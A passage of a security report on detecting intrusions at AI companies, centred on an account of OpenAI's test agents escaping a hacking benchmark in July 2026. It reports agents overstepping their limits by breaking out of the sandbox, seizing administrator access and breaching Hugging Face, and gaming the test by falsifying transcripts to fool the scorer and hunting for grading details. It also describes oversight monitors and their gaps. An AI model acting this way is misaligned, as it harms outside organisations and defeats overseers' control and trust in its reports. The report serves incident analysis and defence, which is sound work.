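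Intruders can also stop a system from creating records. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) reports that a group using BRICKSTORM exploited a flaw in VMware's ESX, the software that runs virtual machines, to act without leaving the usual log entries. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-41709* (2026), an entry in a Spanish government agency's flaw database, gives the flaw a severity score of only 2.7 out of 10. A company fixing its most severe flaws first would have left this one until late. Sending logs to a protected server does not help if the system never writes them, so investigators need a separate source such as network records.

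Experienced investigators also know where evidence survives by accident. Yoder and colleagues recommend a little-known Windows record of logins that often goes back much further than the ordinary logs. In the Storm-0558 case, the US government used a legal order to obtain a disk image from the company that had rented the intruders a server. The image helped the State Department identify another compromised account.

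### The skills and where an AI company would use them

The table matches the main skills to the systems of a frontier AI company.

| Skill | Where the cases called for it | Where an AI company would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | The altered Orion update; samples of BRICKSTORM | Model-serving software, chip drivers and software packages used in training |
| Firmware and hardware analysis | The unknown registers in iPhones | AI chips, network cards and server management controllers |
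| Memory forensics | A password stealer that BRICKSTORM's users installed on vCenter by changing only its memory | Cluster control systems and inference servers, before anyone restarts them |
| Identity and cloud log analysis | The second phone at FireEye; the forged Microsoft tokens | Accounts and automated services that can open the weights |
| Threat hunting | Appliances and old backups | Storage systems, network switches and other machines without EDR |

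Identity analysis probably transfers most easily. A company could adapt State's rule by listing every account and program that normally opens the weights and investigating any others that open them. FireEye's clue, a newly registered login device, is still useful. SC Media reports that a group using BRICKSTORM also registered a new device in at least one case.

Cluster control systems, which decide what runs on each machine and with which data, need similar attention. An intruder who controls one could start a job that reads the weights and disguise it as an ordinary experiment. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) describes a Chinese state group that broke into comparable systems, which companies use to manage networks and devices centrally. This meant the group didn't have to move from one machine to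 the next, and it left few forensic traces. In several cases the group also erased or altered logs. A threat hunter at an AI company could look for short-lived jobs that opened the weights, then check with the researchers whose accounts started them.

A server management controller is a small computer inside a server that lets administrators restart or repair it remotely, even when the main processor is off. It runs its own firmware, and security software on the main processor may not detect what happens there. A firmware analyst can compare the controller's software with a trusted copy and work out what any difference does. Network monitoring also helps. Yoder and colleagues advise treating traffic from an appliance's management address to the internet as very suspicious unless it goes to the manufacturer. An AI company could block all internet traffic from these addresses and deliver updates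 another way.

Triangulation shows the risk of relying too heavily on attestation, the hardware-signed measurement of the software on a machine. The attackers used a feature of the chip itself, so the weakness would have been there even if every piece of firmware had matched Apple's approved version. There is no public evidence that AI chips contain a similar feature. Finding one would take someone with Larin's skills and probably the chipmaker's help.

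### How much of this required reverse engineering?

The first known clue in every case was an odd login, mailbox access or network connection. Spotting it didn't require reading compiled code, but someone had to keep the right records and investigate activity that could easily have been innocent. Investigators can also achieve a lot with little malware analysis. In the Storm-0558 case, Microsoft uncovered the forgery by examining the tokens and stopped it by revoking a key.

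Reverse engineering mattered more once an investigation was under way. Without it, FireEye would have known it had an intruder but might never have suspected the Orion update. It could have cleaned its network and left the hidden code in place, and thousands of other Orion customers would have had no warning. Apple could fix the flaws behind Triangulation only after someone had identified them. Past malware analysis can also help with detection, because investigators can search for the code and connections it identified.

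Deep reverse engineering was essential in some cases, but victims don't always have to do it themselves. Thousands of companies benefited from FireEye's analysis of Orion. An AI company can't count on outsiders to analyse its private serving software, but it has the source code, so its engineers can rebuild the program and compare it with the copy on a suspect server. That is usually much easier than working from compiled code alone.

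Responders usually can't wait for forensics and reverse engineering before containing an intrusion, because an attacker can take a copy of a model's weights in hours. FireEye found the Orion implant within days of announcing its breach, while Kaspersky's work took more than six months.

Like the rest of the published record, these four cases leave out intrusions that nobody detected. FireEye and Kaspersky investigate intrusions as a business and can win customers by publishing their findings, so the sample probably overstates how often victims do deep reverse engineering. The sample also makes logs look more reliable than they are, because an intruder who left nothing unusual in them would be much less likely to appear in it. Luck may also have helped, since Microsoft believes an earlier disruption had forced Storm-0558 to use infrastructure that was easier to identify.

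The victims that noticed nothing give a better idea of how likely an organisation is to detect an intrusion. The State Department detected Storm-0558 itself, but Microsoft had to identify the other 21 organisations affected. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* counts nine US government agencies and roughly 100 other victims. According to Mandia, they did not know until someone told them, though many presumably had competent security teams.

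An AI company that is starting to build its security team would probably benefit more from complete logs and analysts with time to check minor alerts than from a full-time firmware specialist. It also needs someone who can do a first analysis of a suspicious file the same day, and a standing agreement with vetted outside experts who can analyze it more thoroughly.

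## The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's test agents

The fullest public record of an intrusion at an AI company describes one that the company's own models carried out. In July 2026, OpenAI was giving a hacking test to AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task on their own. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble in late May but did not begin shutting the test down for good until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

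### A test with one way out

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and prove that the attack works by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI says in its August technical report that it switched off its usual filters against dangerous hacking to measure the most the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But agents sometimes had to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, an internal package server that could download from the internet.

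The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave notes for one another on the Artifactory server and make it fetch things from the internet. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

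| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message on Artifactory | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Became administrators of Artifactory | An alert reported a port sweep; on-call staff let the run continue |
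| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working | OpenAI opened a security incident and rebuilt the server |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and built a new message board | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced the breach; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
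| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert at 12:03 led staff to start stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | Matching credentials connected the two investigations, and OpenAI went public |

### Three warnings before the break-in

The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, and the team that saw the activity in late May had evidence that both rules had been broken. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whom the team told. Researchers often see models cheat in training, so the team may have regarded this as a research problem rather than a security breach. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its traditional categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it can require several kinds of specialist.

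On 26 May, the agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform to reach other sites. OpenAI found this in its later investigation, and it is unclear whether anyone at the company knew at the time. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July break-in.

The second warning came on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, an attempt to find which machines on a network offer a particular service. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the rest of the network. Despite this good diagnosis, the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

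OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Responders would expect a hacking test to produce suspicious traffic, so the explanation may have made the alert seem harmless. But they had found the agents somewhere the agents were not supposed to be, which should have been enough to pause the run. The agents had become administrators of Artifactory the day before and had created two administrator accounts. OpenAI first reports finding evidence of such an account on 5 July, although checking the server's list of administrators might have revealed both accounts in June.

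The third warning came late on 4 July, a Saturday and a public holiday, when the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account, altered settings, and add-ons that could run commands. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. OpenAI also told JFrog, which makes Artifactory, about the flaw the agents had used.

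This was a quick and fairly thorough response to a compromised server, but it left the agents in place. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the internet again. They had a new message board 16 hours later. Some of these agents ran on the research model, which had been in training while the first board and the internet were available, so deleting the board could not remove what the model had learned from using it.

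By then, one team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had identified it in June. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the July response were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. The sensors had worked each time, but teams failed to pass information to one another and may also have been unwilling to interrupt a test. A shared record of past cases, searchable by the name of the affected server, might have led the July responders to the June findings within minutes.

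OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly on how serious these misses were. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The shorter public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have" and cites weak escalation as a contributing cause.

### Hugging Face investigates with AI

The agents turned to Hugging Face because they guessed it might hold material about their test. They first extracted internal data from one of its servers early on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon they began running commands there, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

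Hugging Face's monitoring used a language model to triage security signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the connection between several signals exposed the break-in. The company cut off the agents on Monday 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in. It then changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

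The responders then used their own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The filters couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

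Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. The advice seems sound, because a defender who waits may discover during an intrusion that the model is too weak or that nobody has set aside the chips to run it. A frontier developer is less likely to have this problem, because it can switch off the filters on its own models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for vetted defenders, but a company would need to arrange such access in advance to have it in an emergency.

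The more complete reconstruction came at the end of July. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Many of these came from a machine outside its network. The agents had taken over a poorly protected program someone was running on Modal, a cloud provider, and directed the attack from there. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and matched them with its own. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the material the agents had encrypted and split into pieces.

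Hugging Face concluded that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected to hacking tests. OpenAI's report later added details, including that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An investigator with only one company's logs would have had a less complete account.

Recovering the logs was lucky, because a careful intruder would have erased them or never left them on a machine that someone else could reach. The agents were careless with other evidence too. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, a study by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 files they left in public repositories.

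### The alert that OpenAI acted on

When Hugging Face announced the breach on Thursday 16 July, it knew the intruder was an autonomous AI system but not which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI staff had been cleaning up after agents that had broken into one of OpenAI's servers, but nobody appears to have connected the two events. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) says, citing Reuters, that OpenAI noticed the attack well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI had been told.

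Meanwhile, OpenAI's own systems were still exposed. On 13 July agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign its administrator tokens, and they left a copy, along with code for forging tokens, in a part of the server that anyone could read without logging in. On 19 July agents based on another unreleased model found these files in a separate test and made themselves administrators again. They did not need a hidden program on the server because they could produce new credentials at any time. In a case like this, evicting the intruder requires replacing every key it may have seen, even if a search for malicious software finds nothing.

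At 12:03 UTC that Sunday, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests to identity systems from accounts associated with Artifactory. The agents were moving quickly by then:

- By 14:43 they had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring.
- At 15:59 they took full control of an underlying server.
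- At 16:48 they created another administrator account.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI doesn't report any attempt by the agents to use the sensor credentials, but an intruder who wanted to stay hidden might have used them to try to disable the monitoring. A company should therefore keep the credentials for its security tools away from the systems those tools monitor.

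At that point OpenAI still did not know about the link with Hugging Face. The agents had been storing material in someone else's account at an outside company, and responders preserved the files they found there. On 20 July the responders discovered Hugging Face credentials in these files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials because its attacker had used them.

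Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account in its own evidence. Two unrelated attacks would be very unlikely to have all of this in common. If the two companies had compared lists of credentials and server names when OpenAI first made contact on 17 July, they might have found the connection two days before the agents took over OpenAI's cluster. That would have depended on how much Hugging Face had already found, and on whether OpenAI suspected that it might be involved as more than a concerned customer.

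### Containment and a missed checkpoint

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six groups of programs that the agents had started. Later that day they blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. They eventually removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI also started rebuilding the whole compromised cluster, along with its database and storage, whereas on 5 July it had replaced only the Artifactory server.

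OpenAI took longer to contain the models than the accounts. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the family of research models was shut down and its weights were locked away. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible and of models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in a 28 July update to its first public statement that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it. The next day, staff found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

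This delay of almost a week is a warning that companies can lose track of copies of model weights. OpenAI overlooked a copy even though it had the full attention of its executives, outside experts and every legitimate means of searching its own systems. RAND's SL2 measures include searches for stray copies of the weights, and a company that ran them regularly would have a more reliable list of copies when it needed one. OpenAI has since begun building a tool that can find and stop tests across the company by type of work, agent or task, which suggests that its responders had no quick way to do this in July.

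In response, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. Stopping a single test on 27 June would have been far less disruptive, though the on-call staff could not have known that.

### What outside investigators could check

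OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study risks from AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. After six days of work at OpenAI's offices, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

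Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The agents' written reasoning indicated that they were instead looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to generate the flags, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Nobody could have inferred all this from network logs, which rarely show why an intruder acted.

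Wijk and colleagues first had to establish whether they had enough evidence. For their first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts of individual agents, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later supplied 1,196 fuller transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set, using a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators then picked 100 of the board's messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

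Agents falsified some of the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, they made it look as though they were running one command while they ran another, in order to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this and might have missed more skilful forgeries. OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered some messages. They thought this unlikely, but logs stored out of the agents' reach would have shown whether it had happened.

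Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The model's safety filters hindered the analysis, as they had for Hugging Face, until OpenAI provided a version without them. GPT-5.6 Sol also made mistakes. One instance left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third played down an agent's deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code.

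Another problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack it was used to analyze. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any. A company investigating its own models could reduce this risk by repeating important parts of the analysis with another developer's model and having people check a random sample of the original records.

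METR took no payment for the work, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues judged that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreed scope of METR's work excluded OpenAI's response. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. The public account of who knew what in May, June and July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

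### Thirty minutes to find a reason not to stop

OpenAI's main change is wider monitoring of its models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. An automated monitor checks this reasoning and the agent's actions for signs of cheating, sabotage or attempts to get around security. OpenAI already used such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests. It now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

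OpenAI also aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is working on a system that would stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

The alert on 19 July came from a conventional security tool, but if these limits had applied to it, staff would have known by 12:33 and paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the 956 secrets. The limits are still slow for an attack by many agents at once, and OpenAI eventually aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

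The rule about false alarms may matter more than the number of minutes. On-call staff would now need a reason to let a run continue, and on 27 June they apparently did not see enough reason to stop it. But a tired responder might still dismiss real misbehaviour as a normal part of a hacking test. To prevent this, OpenAI is listing behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to cross a security boundary. The activity in late May and on 27 June would have met both descriptions. The new plan will also specify who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, a decision OpenAI had to make before 7 July.

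OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI had improved its monitors for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the test was easier than catching something new. The company has not published how often the monitors raise false alarms with these settings. If there are several false alarms a night, responders will be under pressure to clear alerts quickly, and the 30-minute rule could become a formality.

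Other changes would also help against human intruders. OpenAI is adding sensors to detect programs gaining privileges they should not have, setting decoys, and regularly using its own models to attack its research systems and test their defences. It is also introducing a common minimum level of monitoring across its research environments.

### How a weight thief would differ

OpenAI's report describes no theft of model weights, though it never states that none occurred. The agents were trying to get better test scores, and no published evidence suggests that they looked for weights. The case therefore tests whether OpenAI could notice an intruder in its research systems, but gives little indication of whether it would have caught a terabyte of data leaving them. On 12 July, agents brought a 731-megabyte file from outside into the research environment through Artifactory, and OpenAI reports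 no alert about it at the time, which is slightly discouraging.

A spy would have been much quieter than the agents, which overloaded a server, posted thousands of messages on it, and explained their intentions in writing as they went. OpenAI still took nearly eight weeks from their first internet access to find and stop them, so a patient human with the same access could probably have stayed longer. A human intruder also leaves no chain of thought to read afterwards, and the company can't switch a human off to end the intrusion.

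However, the agents had an advantage that outsiders usually lack, because everyone expected a hacking test to cause strange activity. An outsider could gain the same cover by disguising a job as a test, so security staff need an up-to-date list of which tests are running, on which machines, and what behaviour each test permits.

Hugging Face's experience is a better guide to an attack from outside. Its responders did not know who the intruder was and had no help from OpenAI at first, but they still stopped the attack and reconstructed most of it. They did so with good logs, AI tools for sorting alerts and reading evidence, and people willing to work around the clock. They too benefited from a noisy intruder, and from the logs it left on the Modal machine.

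### The argument over responsibility

OpenAI calls the incident a warning shot for the whole industry. It attributes the incident partly to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, and stresses that the agents used zero-days. These factors help to explain how the agents escaped, but not why the run continued on 27 June or why testing resumed on 7 July, when the message board was still poorly understood.

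California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept its tests under strict control (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*).

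The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed attacks. They probably vary widely in seriousness. In one incident in the complaint, an agent allegedly got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. If OpenAI's security leaders knew about that at the time, the company would find it harder to argue that an attack on an outside organisation came as a surprise.

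OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesman adds that the company has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

On the published evidence, OpenAI failed mainly in its response. Its tools and staff detected the agents repeatedly, and on 27 June the responders understood much of what was happening. Stopping the test then would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, if OpenAI had also found out why the agents were behaving this way before restarting it. However, deciding whether to stop the test was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts the same staff had correctly dismissed that month, so outsiders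 can't tell how much this one stood out.

The missing details may still emerge. Detrow and Myrow report that 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, and that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the whole industry. They also quote Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, who thinks the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account. Unless the two sides settle first, that evidence might show whom the team told in late May and why the on-call staff let the run continue.

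## Other known thefts and breaches at AI companies

Models from companies other than OpenAI have also got out of tests. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic* notes that several leading labs reported in 2026 that their models had left isolated environments and entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed such cases. None of these cases is as fully documented in public as the Hugging Face intrusion. Most of the remaining incidents at AI companies involve people, who generally obtained documents, messages and conversations rather than models.

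### OpenAI's internal forum

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, relies on two people familiar with the incident, who said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI.

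OpenAI executives told employees and the board about the breach in April 2023. They did not tell the public because the hacker had not taken any information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, and they saw no threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual. OpenAI has not publicly explained how it reached that conclusion. Attributing an attack is difficult even for specialists with good evidence, and an intelligence officer would have good reason to pose as a lone hacker.

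It is unclear who first noticed the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, or how long it lasted. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had found and fixed the underlying problem. Forum posts are too small for a limit on outgoing data to prevent their theft, so a company that wants to catch this kind of theft has to monitor its office tools as well as its training clusters.

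### The engineer who copied Google's files by hand

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, worked on the software that runs AI chips in the company's data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered the design of Google's chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. None of the charges involved model weights.

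Google had software that tracked uploads from company computers, but Ding got around it by copying text and screenshots into the notes application on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. According to The Wire China, a Google security engineer testified that this stripped out the authors' names and folder locations that the software used to recognise confidential material. The software also recorded six million events a day, so even if it had raised an alert for only one in 100,000, analysts would have had 60 alerts a day to check.

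In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 more files. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding said he had no plans to leave and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator then closed the case. Ding was in China at the time, looking for investors in his own company. He had left his badge with an intern, who swiped it to make it look as if Ding was in the office. Google had a system meant to raise an alert when an employee's badge and computer were in different places, but the company did not catch the mismatch.

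Three weeks later, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. Investigators went back through his network history only after this tip, and found the earlier uploads. Google already had those records on 8 December, so searching them then would probably have exposed the theft. The tip came 19 months after the first upload.

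Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip but did not lock his laptop. The next morning he came in on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from the laptop, half an hour before Google locked it remotely. The logs recorded the deletions, and the FBI later recovered the files from his personal account. A company that suspects an insider should lock the person's devices and accounts at the same time.

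A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026) because the evidence did not show that Ding "knew or intended" to benefit the Chinese government when he took the files (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Prosecutors never showed that he had passed the files to anyone.

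### A recording device behind a television

On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searching an executive conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco offices for surveillance equipment found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026), OpenAI's staff used its AI models to examine copies of the data on the device, and the company concluded that one of its engineers had planted it. OpenAI then restricted the engineer's access in stages and coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. The staged restrictions gave investigators time while limiting the suspect's access to the company's systems.

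The conference room had no camera when someone installed the device, but cameras elsewhere placed the engineer near it nearly a dozen times in September. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) also reports that an unattended bag in another room held his wallet, identification and a second, similar recorder. The device, which OpenAI called sophisticated, was built around a small circuit board that anyone can buy. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) identifies the board's model.

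The Justice Department dates the installation to about 28 September, so the team found this device within roughly two days (Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*). But prosecutors say the engineer's computer held recordings of meetings from throughout September, along with AI-generated transcripts, and that he had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. If they are right, the eavesdropping went on for up to a month. OpenAI has said it has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data.

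The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage or stolen trade secrets. A week later one of the prosecutors said that investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on bail, remarking that there was "no spy story" at present (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*).

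Whatever the verdict, the case adds the need for people who can search rooms for hidden electronics and extract data from an unfamiliar device without destroying it. A team of only network and malware specialists would lack these skills.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

Anthropic pays outside researchers who find and report flaws in its systems. These included researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of DOGE, the US government's disbanded cost-cutting office. They spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

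According to Cathedral, the agents could reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and workplace messages. Inc. Russia, which summarises the Washington Post's report, adds that some of the messages discussed Anthropic's frontier models. Anthropic describes the systems reached as a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which also held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It says Cathedral did not reach source code, model weights or customers' conversations.

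These accounts are mostly consistent, and the main dispute is over Cathedral's conduct and the importance of its findings. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all it had done. Cathedral says it followed industry practice and minimised its access to data. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so it benefits from a dramatic finding, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to play the finding down. Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's findings and considered them serious.

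Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day (TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*). It is unclear how much the agents had already read. But Anthropic accused Cathedral of leaving things out of its report, which it could only do if it had its own records for comparison. This suggests that its logging of these systems was fairly good.

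It's mildly reassuring that a break-in to the sales and personnel systems did not reach the weights, but it is unclear whether Cathedral's agents tried to reach them. A spy could also use salary records and private messages to work out which employees to approach.

A supplier was also the weak point when a doctored Anthropic tool appeared on Cursor's marketplace. The attack began with the theft of a key held by Fireworks, and neither Cursor nor Anthropic could have found that theft in its own logs alone. After Cathedral's report, Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their makers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. A company can disconnect services quickly only if it knows which outside products connect to which of its systems.

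### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026).

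The defences against weight theft would not have detected any of this, because the weights never moved and the model really had written the answers. The volume of data was also small. If the average answer was 4 kilobytes, 16 million answers would total 64 gigabytes, about half an hour of output from the GPT-4-sized service that Brown and colleagues assumed.

Detection therefore depends on recognising customers who disguise their purpose. The average account in the February campaigns made fewer than 700 requests in total, which is normal for a programmer, so a limit on each account would catch little and analysts have to link the accounts to one another. Anthropic looked for prompts that were unusually repetitive and focused on a few abilities, then attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, data about the requests and reports from other companies (Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms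 Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*). One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to disguise it.

Later campaigns were larger. In September, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. They used just over 3,500 accounts, and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) explains that all of them sent the same fixed instruction, which revealed the connection. Moonshot's method was harder to detect. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its own customers' questions to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers to them as its own model's (Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026)). Questions from real people look normal, so analysts would have to rely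 on signs that the accounts were working together.

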